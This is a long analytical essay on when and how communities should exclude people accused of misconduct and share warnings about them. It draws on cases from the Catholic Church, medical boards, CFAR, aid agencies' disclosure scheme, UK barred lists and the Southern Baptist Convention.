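The arithmetic behind standards of proof also applies to exclusion, but using the probability that the person will do harm in future. That probability may be low even when an old allegation is certainly true, or worryingly high when nobody has proved anything.

Suppose p is the probability that a person is dangerous, W is the harm done by excluding someone harmless, and H is the harm done by keeping someone dangerous. Excluding the person does less expected harm than keeping them when p is greater than W / (W + H). If H is nine times W, the threshold is 10%.

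A narrower measure, such as a ban from overnight events, might burden a harmless person a fifth as much as a full ban and prevent half the harm. It would then be better than doing nothing when p × H/2 is greater than (1 − p) × W/5. If H is still nine times W, this means p must be above about 4%. The table shows the expected benefit of each measure compared with doing nothing, in units of W.

| Chance that the person is dangerous | Full ban | Narrower measure |
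|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.3 |
| 30% | +2.0 | +1.2 |

When p is 10%, the full ban only breaks even, while the narrower measure is clearly worthwhile. The ban becomes the better option only when p reaches about 15%. An organiser who considers only a full ban or no action will therefore ban some people when a narrower measure would have been better, and do nothing about others who needed one.

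If organisers use a 10% threshold and exclude ten people who each have exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous, they should expect nine of the ten to be harmless. This threshold follows from the assumption that one dangerous person does as much damage as nine wrongful bans. Members who see the exclusions may not accept that trade-off, and some may stop reporting minor problems for fear of ending a friend's career. W and H leave out this effect on trust in the process. They also leave out deterrence, which favours exclusion because a visible penalty may restrain people who were never under suspicion.

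The least reliable number is p. Nobody can tell a 5% risk from a 20% risk after talking to three people, and organisers tend to underestimate the danger from a charming friend and overestimate it from an awkward stranger. The formula is most useful when the result is far from the threshold. When it is close, the sensible choice is to take a minor, reversible measure while finding out more.

### Priests whom bishops returned to work

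For decades, the Catholic Church in the United States responded to sexual abuse by priests with measures short of exclusion. *The Causes and Context of Sexual Abuse of Minors by Catholic Priests* (Terry, Smith and colleagues, 2011), a John Jay College of Criminal Justice study for the American bishops, examined the results using diocesan records, surveys and the files of treatment centres.

Before 1980, dioceses first responded to a report by reprimanding the priest and returning him to duty in about 35% of cases, and by sending him for a professional evaluation in another 33%. Over the following decades they increasingly used evaluation and leave instead of reprimands, and by 2000–2003 they were reprimanding priests and returning them to duty in fewer than 4% of cases. Between 1950 and 2002, 1,624 priests received treatment for abusing minors. The treatment centres were generally optimistic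 about their results, and in the 1990s most of the 32 dioceses that answered a survey said they had given treated priests new assignments.

Then church leaders discovered that some treated priests had abused again. The best-known was James Porter, who was hospitalized for treatment several times after reports that he had abused children. He returned to parish work each time, serving in several dioceses, and abused an estimated 200 boys and girls before he left the priesthood in the 1970s. Some bishops also moved priests they knew were abusers to parishes where nobody knew their history, and either didn't tell parishioners the reason or misled them about it.

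Terry and colleagues could not say what share of treated priests abused again, because the centres never pooled their follow-up data. The records may also make treated priests look worse than they were, for two reasons. Bishops sent the most serious offenders to specialist centres, so priests who went there before 1990 had an average of six known victims, compared with three for all priests accused by then. Victims also often came forward decades later, so a priest who returned from treatment in 1995 might face a new allegation about something he had done in 1975, which could be mistaken for a relapse.

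The evidence is still enough to condemn the practice. The bishops had no good way of telling which priests were safe, the treatment was experimental, and the risk fell on children whose parents knew nothing about it. In the formula, H was enormous and W was the loss of one kind of job. In 1992 a commission in Chicago recommended that priests who had abused minors never return to work with access to them, but left other kinds of work open. In 2002 the American bishops adopted a national rule that a priest be permanently removed from ministry after a single established act of abuse. The rule is in the norms that accompany the USCCB's *Charter for the Protection of Children and Young People* (2026), which the bishops' conference revised in June.

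Even a strict rule from the beginning would have come too late for most victims. More than 80% of the abuse cases now known had happened by 1985, but dioceses had received reports of only 6% of those by then. Earlier research by the John Jay team found that dioceses that acted promptly on reports had, on average, fewer abusive priests and shorter periods of abuse. Prompt action probably helped, though these dioceses may also have been better run in other ways.

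### Doctors whom regulators sanctioned twice

Medical boards keep better records, and their figures look more encouraging at first. Washington state's medical licensing body disciplined 975 clinicians between 2008 and 2020, and disciplined 66 of them (6.8%) again, according to *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022). In Canada, about 6% of the psychiatrists disciplined over ten years were repeat offenders, and they accounted for 11% of the cases (*The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada*). Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred's 2007 study of American boards reported a much higher rate, about 20%, among doctors with severe sanctions.

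All of these count repeat discipline, which is much rarer than repeat misconduct. The Washington clinicians who were repeat offenders had drawn an average of 3.2 complaints before the commission first disciplined them, and that first action came an average of 7.3 years after a complaint. Clinicians whom it first disciplined in 2018 had little time to be counted as repeat offenders. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* (AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) covers doctors who had lost hospital privileges, or had a malpractice claim paid on their behalf, because of sexual misconduct. Medical boards had not disciplined about 70% of them for it.

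None of the Washington repeat offenders first disciplined for sexual misconduct were disciplined for it again, but there were only a handful of them. The more useful finding is that almost half of the repeat discipline was for breaking an earlier order. Two of the four solo practitioners first disciplined for sexual misconduct had broken one. In 2017 the commission began assigning each sanctioned clinician a compliance officer, who explains the order and checks in regularly. A conference that tells someone to stay away from the bar likewise needs a person on site who knows about the condition and is willing to enforce it.

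Who sits on the panel also seems to matter. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, compared cases from one American state with cases from the United Kingdom, which requires more legal expertise, more lay input, and guidance on how to decide. British panels imposed harsher outcomes, which Allensworth and Gallagher think were more appropriate. The two countries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the panels. But doctors judging doctors are in much the same position as researchers judging a colleague whose work they admire. With a written guide to penalties, researchers would at least have to explain why that colleague should get less than the guide recommends.

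### How learned societies expel members

The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society of Earth and space scientists, rewrote its ethics policy in September 2017 so that harassment, discrimination and bullying count as scientific misconduct, as fabrication and plagiarism do. The policy covers members and anyone else taking part in AGU's activities. The penalties include a written reprimand, the loss of volunteer posts or awards, and expulsion. AGU treats its inquiries as confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it imposes these penalties.

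The National Academy of Sciences elects members for life, and it had no way to expel one for misconduct until its members voted to create one in 2019. More than a year later the academy had expelled nobody, and its president, Marcia McNutt, explained that nobody had filed a complaint. Complaints followed once this became public. In May 2021 the academy expelled the astronomer Geoffrey Marcy, whose university had found in 2015 that he had violated its sexual harassment policy. In June it expelled the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, whose university had reached a similar finding in 2018. Marcy had apologised publicly but said he did not agree with every complaint. Ayala denied that he had ever intentionally harassed anyone. In October 2021 the academy expelled a third member, out of nearly 3,000.

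The academy relies on other institutions' findings instead of investigating cases itself. This spares complainants a second inquiry and spares the academy work it isn't equipped to do, but it also meant that Marcy remained a member for more than five years after the finding against him. A conference or funder could adopt the same rule, but it would apply only to people whose employers had investigated them, and many of the people who worry event organisers have no employer.

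### The Brent Dill case

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had a panel of its own and later regretted its decision. Brent Dill, the leader of the Black Lotus camp, began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. He attended CFAR's workshops and alumni reunions, and worked at three of its events as a volunteer or contractor.

In January 2018 a former partner took allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, which CFAR had set up to advise on who could come to its events. The council had three unpaid members, one of whom was on CFAR's staff. In April it recommended against a ban. It left the allegations out of its report because of privacy concerns, and CFAR's leaders followed its advice without learning of them.

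That September, three posts on Medium set out allegations against him. The council emailed people in the community, using the accuser's name and wrongly claiming that the posts contained nothing new. Two days later CFAR disbanded the council, apologised, and barred Dill from all its activities until someone could review the case properly. It called the ban an appropriate precaution for any such allegation, "proven or not".

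The following March, CFAR published a longer account, saying that it considered the allegations credible and believed that Dill had routinely manipulated people and had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. This was CFAR's own judgement rather than a court's verdict. Defender, a pseudonymous associate who has welcomed Dill into another community, disputes it in *Brent Dill* (2026). Defender maintains that almost all the claims against Dill make him look better once someone examines them and that nobody who knows him thinks he is dangerous, but does not give Dill's own version of events.

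Some of the mistakes CFAR listed came well before the panel. Several employees had found Dill manipulative and had kept him away from some events, but they decided case by case, with no policy. Nobody had searched for his earlier writing, which might have revealed that several communities had already removed him. CFAR also judged that it had given the council too few resources. The council had not studied how to investigate abuse and had no rule about when to contact other former partners to look for a pattern. Its report repeated Dill's descriptions of himself almost word for word.

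CFAR thought its decision to let Dill help at a 2017 summer programme for high school students was especially unwise. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and had persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the programme's director to allow it. Other staff stepped in to stop it, but by then the student had decided not to go. The student does not believe that they were harmed. CFAR then stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but let him attend other events, including two parties after the council had received the allegations.

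CFAR had enough reason to keep him out of the summer programme without knowing anything about his relationships. Its staff already thought that he was manipulative and that he dismissed ordinary ethical norms. He would have lost very little by missing a few weeks of volunteering, and the possible harm to teenagers was serious, so even a small probability of danger justified excluding him. The council later made a similar mistake by considering only whether to ban him. When it decided not to, he kept all his access, including to parties where he could meet newcomers.

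A decision not to exclude someone can also do harm. CFAR feared that people would have trusted Dill more because an apparently impartial panel had cleared him. A panel that decides against a ban should therefore state what it examined and how little its decision proves.

CFAR's rule of banning first and investigating later is reasonable for serious allegations, but it needs a time limit. Otherwise anyone could remove a rival for years by making an accusation that nobody investigates. In *Why I am no longer supporting REACH*, Hoffman withdrew his support from a Berkeley community space in 2018 because it had banned someone for undisclosed reasons and, months later, had shown no visible progress on its investigation. Organisers should set a period at the start, after which a provisional ban lapses or at least goes to someone new for review.

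Removing someone works best when that person alone is causing the trouble. A former member of Black Lotus told Brennan that when Dill was not there, the camp produced experiences he still cherishes. At Leverage, no single person was to blame, so it would have been harder to decide whom to ban. Its managers disliked firing people, and moved those who were hurting others from one research group to the next, much as bishops had moved abusive priests between parishes.

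### A club that removed people

An anonymous 2023 post on the EA Forum described a hobby club that acted more firmly. The club drew dozens of people each week, mostly men and many from technical fields. It was known as a place to find casual sex, and it had a serious problem with harassment and assault that the writer, a member, didn't notice for several years.

After enough reports came in, the leaders banned everyone accused of assault. They warned people for lesser offences and removed those who did not change. They also told established members not to pursue anyone in their first year at the club, replaced leaders who had been accused, and moved parties from houses to pubs. According to the writer, reports then fell drastically, and there were no more of serious assault. The writer could recall two later cases of misconduct, both of which ended in a quick removal. Membership fell a little.

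This is one person's recollection of events spread over many years, and the writer had joined the leadership that made the changes. Fewer reports might mean fewer incidents, or fewer people willing to report. The writer believes the club removed nobody by mistake, but it banned people on accusation alone, so it had no reliable way to find out. Because the leaders changed so much at once, nobody can tell how much the bans contributed. The rule about newcomers may have helped as much as the bans, since it protected people before anyone had to complain, and without accusing anyone. The club could also control entry at a single door, whereas someone turned away from EA Global can still go to a party nearby.

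### Whether exclusion moves the danger or makes it worse

Exclusion sometimes moves the danger somewhere else. CFAR took in a man whom other communities had already removed, and he was later welcomed elsewhere. Among American doctors in cases of severe wrongdoing, between 20% and 39%, depending on the offence, practised again at some point after the investigation, some in another state.

The clearest measurements come from online forums. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, and Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues followed the users of two. Many left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two other groups that had moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both groups became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the members of one also became more hostile.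 Exclusion thus reduced the groups' reach but may have concentrated the most hostile members of one. These were whole groups posting abuse, and a lone harasser barred from a conference may behave differently.

To study rejection, the psychologist Kipling Williams devised a computer game, Cyberball, in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant after a few turns. Even this makes people feel worse about themselves and less in control. In experiments that Jean Twenge and colleagues published in 2001, students who were told that nobody in their group wanted to work with them gave another participant louder blasts of noise. Andrew Hales and Williams reported in 2018 that people just left out of Cyberball expressed more interest in joining an extreme group. Mark Leary and colleagues examined 15 American school shootings and found signs of rejection in all but two.

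These results deserve less weight than critics of exclusion sometimes give them. The experimenters rejected ordinary students for no reason and measured the effect minutes later. Nobody has randomly assigned harassers to be banned or kept, and the school shootings are weak evidence because a great many rejected teenagers never shoot anyone. Nobody can know whether turning the Zizians away sooner would have calmed or hardened them. The research is better evidence about how to exclude someone than about whether to. The experiments came closest to testing a total, unexplained rejection by everyone at once. Organisers can avoid much of that by giving reasons, limiting the ban to what they think necessary, and not asking the person's friends to drop him.

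There is also a moral reply, which is that someone who runs a retreat has invited people to sleep under the same roof and owes them a protection she does not owe every stranger the banned man might meet. If fear of his reaction were a good enough reason to keep him, the most threatening people would be the hardest to remove, and the women they had harassed would suffer for everyone else's peace of mind. This seems to justify the ban, but the people in the next community matter just as much, and an organiser who foresees that he will go there has some responsibility to them too.

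### Appeal and return

The excluded person should receive the decision in writing. It should state what the exclusion covers, when it ends or comes up for review, as many of the reasons as confidentiality allows, and who will hear an appeal. The appeal can be limited to whether there is new evidence, whether the organisers followed their own rules, and whether a milder measure would have been enough. In a small organisation, someone from another organisation will probably have to hear it.

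A ban with a fixed term is easy to administer, but it ends whether or not the person has changed. The alternative is to require the person to show that it is safe for them to return. A British doctor whom a tribunal has struck off must normally wait five years before applying to practise again, and then has to persuade a tribunal. A conference could reasonably readmit someone to daytime events first and leave overnight events and mentoring until later, if ever. The Chicago commission's distinction is useful here, because a person can return to a community without returning to the role in which they did harm. Wise listed second chances among the balances she was unsure her team had struck correctly, and later clarified that she meant people who had made inappropriate comments, not people who had committed assault.

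A way for excluded people to return would also help complainants. In a comment on *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, a reader regretted that the surrounding culture has no "absolution process", since people may keep quiet if they think speaking up will ruin someone's life over something less than catastrophic. A ban that can end also does less harm to a wrongly excluded person than a permanent one. This lowers W in the formula, so organisers can justify the ban on weaker evidence.

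Before an excluded person returns, the organisers should tell the people who complained, so that they do not first find out at the event, and ask them whether anything has happened since. They may have no objection, or they may know something the organisers do not.

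## Passing information from one organisation to the next

In 2011 the charity Oxfam investigated staff in Haiti over the use of prostitutes and let its country director there resign. Another aid agency, Action Against Hunger, then hired him to run its work in Bangladesh. It later said it had checked his references with Oxfam and heard nothing about the investigation. When newspapers reported the story in 2018, the director denied using prostitutes. Even an employer who believed him would have wanted to know about the inquiry before hiring him.

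The first employer gains little from giving a candid reference, which might provoke a lawsuit and would mostly protect people the employer has never met. Campaigners in British universities call the result of employers' silence "pass the perpetrator". According to Times Higher Education's *‘Missed opportunity’ as harassment disclosure drive lacks support*, staff accused of sexual harassment can leave during an investigation and take a job elsewhere without having to mention it. Wonkhe's *There are ways to share information to make campuses safer* describes cases where the university finishes the investigation but lets the person resign before being dismissed.

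There are several remedies, and some need far more central power than others.

| Remedy | How the information travels | Who keeps the record | Central authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among employers | The new employer asks the old ones | Each employer, about its own staff | A small office to run the agreement |
| Central register | Employers report to it and search it | The register | A government or regulator that can compel reports |
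| Disclosure law | The old employer must answer, or the applicant must declare | Each employer | A legislature |
| Public list | Anyone can look it up | The publisher | None, but someone must accept the legal risk |
| Shared contact person | Organisers ask before they invite or hire | The contact | None, if enough people trust the same contact |
| Whisper network | Acquaintances warn one another in private | Nobody | None |

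### The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, which aid agencies set up in January 2019, links independent employers by agreement alone. It has no database, and its coordinator never sees a record about an individual. An organisation joins when its head sends an email committing it to the rules. Membership is free, and members can leave at any time.

According to the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions*, member organisations' main promises are to ask previous employers about sexual misconduct before hiring anyone and to answer when other employers ask. Members also submit yearly totals of the checks they made and the candidates they rejected.

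The check comes just before a job offer. The recruiting organisation tells the candidate about it and sends a form, the statement of conduct, to every employer the candidate has had in at least the past five years. It must send the form even to employers that are not members. Only staff whom the previous employer has authorised may fill in the form.

Dordregter and Slootweg (2020) reproduce the questions in *Implementation toolkit for the Inter-Agency Misconduct Disclosure Scheme*. The form asks whether the employer found that the candidate had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment while working there. If so, it asks what the misconduct was, what disciplinary measure the employer imposed, and when. An optional question asks whether the candidate is under investigation now. The employer can answer yes or no, or state that it is unable to answer. It must also identify the definitions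 of misconduct it used, since agencies may differ on what counts as harassment.

The recruiting organisation then decides whether to hire the person. The Scheme does not forbid hiring someone with a finding against them, and the organisation might reasonably treat a warning for crude jokes differently from a dismissal for assault.

Members also promise to finish an investigation after the accused person has left, and to send a new statement if it ends in a finding. In principle this stops people from escaping a finding by resigning. Dordregter and Slootweg, who were advising a group of Dutch agencies, thought the promise would be very hard to keep in practice. Dutch law requires a former employee's consent to a reference, and few people would agree in advance to the disclosure of an unfinished inquiry. They advised the agencies to give no reference until a serious investigation was over.

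To deal with refusals in general, recruiters treated a reference without the statement as a negative one. Refusing therefore hurts a guilty person's chances of being hired, but an innocent person who objects to the form on principle would look the same as a guilty one.

### Checks, answers and rejections

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Implementation Data* give yearly figures for the first five years. The last two columns follow from the others.

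| Year | Recruitments | Requests sent | Answers received | Hires rejected | Requests answered | Rejections per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,381 | 2,681 | 1,850 | 36 | 69% | 13.4 |
| 2020 | 11,014 | 7,795 | 5,817 | 39 | 75% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 18,250 | 18,995 | 16,952 | 71 | 89% | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 29,273 | 57,065 | 51,247 | 88 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 26,166 | 50,667 | 43,651 | 151 | 86% | 3.0 |

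According to the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's latest count, its over 380 member organisations have made more than 220,000 checks and rejected 677 applications, or about 0.3% of checks. The rate per candidate is somewhat higher, because many candidates have more than one former employer. Up to the end of 2023, members rejected about 0.44% of the people they were recruiting.

The 677 rejections include candidates whom members turned down because information was missing as well as those with a finding against them, and the Scheme does not publish the two separately. One person who applied to three members could also account for three rejections. The total is therefore not a count of abusers. CHS Alliance's *Misconduct Disclosure Scheme prevents hundreds of potential SEAH cases*, whose title uses the sector's abbreviation for sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment, treats each rejection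 as a case that might have happened. That is surely true of some rejections, but nobody knows how many.

The count also misses much of what the Scheme might achieve. Someone with a finding against them may see the notice in a job advertisement and not apply, and the count wouldn't record that success. Others get through because they leave a job off their CV, or because nobody ever reported them and their employer has no finding to disclose. *The UK's approach to safeguarding in the humanitarian sector*, a report by Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, found no systematic evaluations or reliable outcome data on efforts to prevent abuse across the sector. It also gave an example of how little reaches an investigator. Of 84,215 calls that a helpline in Uganda's refugee settlements had referred to agencies since 2018, 27 concerned sexual exploitation or abuse.

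The National (2022) reported that the watchdog warned the government against relying too much on employment screening, which had seen "limited use" with locally recruited staff. The Scheme also lets members decide whether to check volunteers and consultants, but it covers trustees and other governing posts, which makes it useful for board appointments.

In its first year, 14 organisations piloted the Scheme, and the head of the aid network Bond told Civil Society that its effectiveness was "truly dependent" on the number that signed up. Suppose 70% of the employers in a field belong, and every member detects and rejects a known abuser. If he applies to five employers at random, the chance that all five belong is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so he has an 83% chance of applying to at least one non-member. If 95% belong, that chance falls to 23%. Partial membership still keeps him out of many organisations,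 but it may also steer him towards those with the weakest safeguards.

The main objection to the Scheme is that it spreads unsound findings as readily as sound ones. Asmita Naik, who co-wrote the 2002 report that first drew global attention to sexual exploitation by aid workers, points out in *Global aid worker register to prevent abuse risks doing more harm* (2020) that nobody checks whether the original investigation was fair. Some employers have reportedly dismissed whistleblowers and victims on invented charges. A worker who wants to challenge a finding has to do so in the country of the employer that made it, and Naik gives the example of someone from South Sudan taking on an organisation in Norway.

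The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme gives candidates some protection. According to its *DPIA*, an assessment of the risks to personal data, candidates can comment on a statement before their old employer sends it, and can give their side to the new one. They may also have a legal right to see their disciplinary record and correct mistakes in it. The assessment also relied on a safeguard that let employers leave out a harassment finding too minor to indicate a real risk.

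The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Advisory Panel Recommendations* (2023) removed members' discretion over what to disclose, requiring them to report every formal disciplinary measure on file. This is simpler and harder to abuse, since an employer can't withhold a friend's offence by calling it minor, but it leaves more to the judgement of a recruiter who has never met the people involved. The panel refused to extend the Scheme to bullying or financial misconduct, and an earlier proposal to look back ten years instead of five also failed.

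Members have reported no upheld complaints or lawsuits arising directly from the Scheme. In the early years, when they reported all complaints, there were also none. Since the wording changed, the total would not include a complaint that a court has not upheld.

### Registers for doctors and carers

The US National Practitioner Data Bank opened in 1990. Hospitals must report to it any restriction of more than 30 days that they place on a doctor's right to treat patients because of competence or conduct. They must also report a doctor who gives up that right during an investigation. They must search the data bank when a doctor applies to practise at the hospital, and every two years afterwards. Licensing boards and malpractice insurers report to it as well. The public can't look up a doctor by name.

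This solves the problem of the quiet resignation only if hospitals report, and they have reported far less than expected. Before the data bank opened, the federal government predicted about 5,000 hospital reports a year. In 2009 the consumer group Public Citizen calculated that the average had been about 650, and that nearly half of American hospitals had never reported anyone. Small hospitals may have had nobody to report, but Public Citizen concluded that some hospitals were avoiding the duty in ways such as keeping suspensions to 30 days or less or not opening investigations.

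A report also does not compel anyone to act. All the doctors in AbuDagga and colleagues' study were in the data bank for sexual misconduct, yet medical boards had not disciplined most of them for it.

A doctor receives a copy of each report and can add a statement to it. If the hospital refuses to correct an error, the doctor can ask the federal health department to review the report. The department considers whether the report is accurate and whether the hospital had to file it, but not whether the hospital treated the doctor fairly, so Naik's complaint about the aid agencies applies here too.

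Britain's barred lists have more force, because a person on a list commits a crime by doing the work it covers, such as teaching children or caring for vulnerable adults. Almost 110,000 people were on the lists for England, Wales and Northern Ireland in March 2026, including 6,431 added in the previous year, according to the Disclosure and Barring Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Scotland keeps its own lists and barred 937 people in 2025, according to Disclosure Scotland's *A year of safeguarding* (2026).

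An employer that removes someone from such work for causing harm or posing a risk of it must refer them to the Service. The duty still applies if the person resigns first. In 2025–26 officials took up 17 suspected failures to refer. In 12 the employer then made the referral, in four the employer turned out to have no duty to refer, and one case was still open. The Service passed none to the police. Seventeen is tiny compared with the tens of thousands of cases the Service receives each year, but it includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it is weak evidence that most employers comply.

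Except in some automatic cases, the Service tells people that it proposes to bar them and gives them about two months to respond. Once barred, they can appeal only over an error of fact or law, and only with a tribunal's permission. Of the 260 appeals that closed in 2025–26, 108 (42%) ended with the person coming off a list. Twelve of those people won at a hearing, 26 were removed because the Service could not defend its original decision, and 70 were removed because of new information.

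People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that 42% of the entries are wrong. But trained caseworkers made these decisions, with quality checks and a chance to reply, and some were still overturned on appeal. An informal list has none of those protections, and its keeper would probably never learn how many mistakes it contained.

British employers can also see some allegations that never led to a conviction, because the police may add relevant information to the most detailed type of criminal record certificate. They did so on 5,461 certificates in 2024, and 198 disputes reached an outside reviewer, according to the Independent Monitor's *Annual Report 2024*. The reviewer asks whether the information is accurate, relevant to the kind of work, and proportionate to disclose. These questions are also useful for anyone else about to pass on a warning, though few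 people outside the police have a reviewer to ask them.

Other registers belong to a single profession or system. Police forces in England and Wales share a barred list, which gained 735 regular officers in the year to March 2025 (College of Policing's *Latest barred list data released*). The United Nations keeps ClearCheck, a database of current and former staff it has found guilty of sexual misconduct. In each case, a government or employer controls the relevant jobs. Nobody has that power over AI safety researchers. The British lists for work with children and vulnerable adults would not stop a barred person from running a reading group for adults.

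### Disclosure laws for schools and universities

American schools long referred to quiet transfers as "passing the trash". In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 15 cases in which schools had hired or kept people with a history of sexual misconduct. In at least 11 cases the person had previously targeted children, and in at least six they used the new position to abuse more children. Some had left their previous school with a positive reference.

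Since 2015, federal law has required states that take federal school funding to bar school employees from helping a colleague find a new job if they know, or have good reason to believe, that the colleague engaged in unlawful sexual misconduct with a child or student. The law makes exceptions, for example when the police have closed the case for lack of evidence. It doesn't require a warning, so a school that sends only the routine personnel file may comply without telling the next school about the suspected misconduct.

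A 2014 Pennsylvania law requires applicants for school jobs to list their previous school employers and any other employer for whom they worked directly with children. Those employers must state within 20 days whether they ever investigated the applicant for abuse or sexual misconduct, unless the allegation proved false, and whether the applicant left while an allegation was pending. The law also bans agreements to keep such matters secret. It resembles the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, except that former employers must answer.

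These laws seem well designed, but there is little evidence of their effect. A 2022 study for the federal Department of Education compared state policies and found that fewer than half the states required schools to check with an applicant's former employers. It did not measure whether the states with this requirement had fewer repeat offenders. No published evaluation seems to have done so, and doing so would be difficult because a law that makes schools record more misconduct could easily make the problem look worse.

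Since 2021, a Washington state law has required universities and colleges to ask job applicants to declare any substantiated finding of sexual misconduct and any current investigation, and to authorise past employers to disclose what they know about such misconduct. The law also bars the institutions from using settlements to hide findings and generally requires them to finish an investigation after the employee resigns. In New Zealand, public agencies ask job applicants to authorise the disclosure of any serious misconduct investigations by other state employers in the past three years, according to the Public Service Commission's *Model Standards Workforce Assurance*.

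England has no equivalent duty for universities, though they may no longer use confidentiality agreements to silence people who complain of harassment. The 1752 Group, which campaigns against sexual misconduct in higher education, published a briefing in January 2024 urging universities to join the aid agencies' scheme, but the campaign has struggled to win support.

A funder can also require disclosure as a condition of its grants. Since 2018 the US National Science Foundation has required universities to report when they find that the leader of a project it funds has committed harassment, or when they place the leader on leave over an allegation. The foundation can then ask the university to replace the leader, and can end the grant if necessary. The rule covers researchers whom the foundation doesn't employ, but it relies on universities to investigate them.

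### The Southern Baptist database

Most of these systems rely on an employer's records or a government's power. The Southern Baptist Convention had neither when it tried to share information among more than 40,000 self-governing churches. A pastor who leaves one church under suspicion can apply to another, where the people choosing him may be a few volunteers who have never hired anyone.

In 2008 the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee, which runs the Convention's business between annual meetings, advised against a national database of abusive ministers. It argued that the Convention had no authority over its churches and pointed them to the government's register of sex offenders. By then a member of the committee's staff was keeping a private list of ministers accused of abuse. The consultancy Guidepost Solutions revealed the list in May 2022, in an inquiry that the churches'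 delegates had demanded. The list had grown to 703 names, and Guidepost believed 409 of these people had been connected with the Convention at some point. The committee published the list within days, with some names blacked out.

The committee was right that it could not dismiss a pastor, but it needed no authority over a church to answer the question "Do you know anything about this man?" The private list shows that collecting the names was feasible. The committee lacked a fair way to check the names and the willingness to risk sharing them.

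A task force then proposed a public website called Ministry Check, along with other reforms, mostly voluntary, according to Christianity Today (2022). Delegates approved it overwhelmingly. The site was to list ministers who had confessed to abuse, been convicted or found liable in court, or been found credibly accused by an independent inquiry on the balance of probabilities.

The Southern Baptist Convention's database of abusers never listed anyone. By February 2024 the volunteers on a second task force had decided that the work was too much for them and wanted to hand it to a new nonprofit, but they had no money for it (Christianity Today (2024)). By June they had vetted nearly 100 names and obtained affordable insurance quotes. Baptist Standard reported that the nonprofit still could not publish the names because the Convention's leaders objected. In its account of the task force's final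 report, Christianity Today (2024) blamed apathy, legal worries and a wish to protect donations for missionary work.

In February 2025 the Executive Committee put the abuse database on hold and said it would help churches use existing databases (Religion News Service, *Abuse database is no longer a priority for Southern Baptist leaders*, 2025). The committee's president, Jeff Iorg, said the next month that legal hurdles had stalled the project (Baptist Standard, *Iorg says abuser database delayed by legal hurdles*, 2025). By June 2026 the Convention was still referring churches to sex-offender registers (Smith, *Once roiled by sexual abuse issue*, Associated Press, 2026). It gave nearly the same advice in 2008. These registers list people with convictions, so they omit a pastor who confessed to his deacons and resigned before anyone called the police.

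The leaders had reason to fear lawsuits. Two people named in the Guidepost report have sued the Convention for defamation, and their cases are pending. Many Southern Baptists now deny that there was ever a crisis. The Convention's new president, Willy Rice, said in 2026 that people had "weaponized" the issue. A 2019 newspaper investigation found about 380 church leaders and volunteers accused over two decades, and sceptics cite this figure because it is small for so many churches. It is a minimum, and the true total is unknown, because the reporters worked from public records such as arrests and lawsuits and could not count abuse that churches had kept secret.

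In August 2026 survivors launched their own database, which lists more than 2,700 people publicly accused of abuse in Protestant churches of all kinds, according to *Survivors Just Built the First National Database of Accused Protestant Abusers* (Brown, 2026). The entries come from court records, official reports, news stories and older archives, and every page carries a notice that the accused are innocent until proven guilty. The main advantage of a public list is that the survivors didn't need any denomination's permission to create it. But they had no access to church files, so a pastor who left quietly is missing from this list too unless someone has already exposed him.

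Bruce Frank, a pastor who led the task force that proposed Ministry Check, still favours a list of credibly accused ministers. He told Smith that the underlying question was "how do you protect the most people in a loosely bonded, decentralized body". The aid agencies answered it by leaving each record with the employer that made it and requiring that employer to reply when someone asks. Self-governing churches could copy much of this without the Convention's leaders having to publish any names, though many churches would first have to learn to investigate complaints and record the results.

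### Whispers, private checks and public posts

The effective altruism and AI safety communities have no disclosure scheme, register or shared list. Much of what their members know about a dangerous person spreads through whisper networks, in which acquaintances privately warn one another. These networks cost nothing, protect the person who speaks, and let people share a vague unease that no formal system would accept. Such a warning may be enough for a woman deciding whom to share a taxi with.

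Informal warnings are less likely to reach newcomers, who need them most, than well-connected regulars. Suppose that one in ten people at a conference knows about a man and would warn a friend. A regular who knows 30 of the people there has a 96% chance of hearing about him, since the chance that none of the 30 knows is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A newcomer who knows three people has a 27% chance. The real gap is probably wider, because the people who know about him tend to know each other. Newcomers are also more likely to be young and to depend on strangers for jobs and introductions.

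The journalist Moira Donegan tried to open up such a network in October 2017, with an anonymous spreadsheet about men in the American media. She had meant it for a small circle of women, but it quickly spread much further, and she took it offline after about twelve hours. By then it named more than 70 men. A note at the top said that it contained only allegations and rumours, but many people outside the circle now had copies and no way of judging which entries to believe.

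A man usually can't correct a rumour about himself, because he doesn't know it exists. He may notice only that invitations have stopped. The rumour can also grow more serious as it spreads, and two people who heard it from the same source may each take the other's version as confirmation. The remedy is to trace the story back to someone who saw what happened, as Wise did with the rumour that had reached a grantmaker.

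Private checks with the Community Health team are meant to get information to an organisation before it makes a decision about someone. A conference organiser can ask about a speaker, an employer about a candidate, a funder about an applicant, and a board about a possible trustee. The team may hold reports from several cities that no single organiser has seen, and it can judge whether an old complaint matters for the role.

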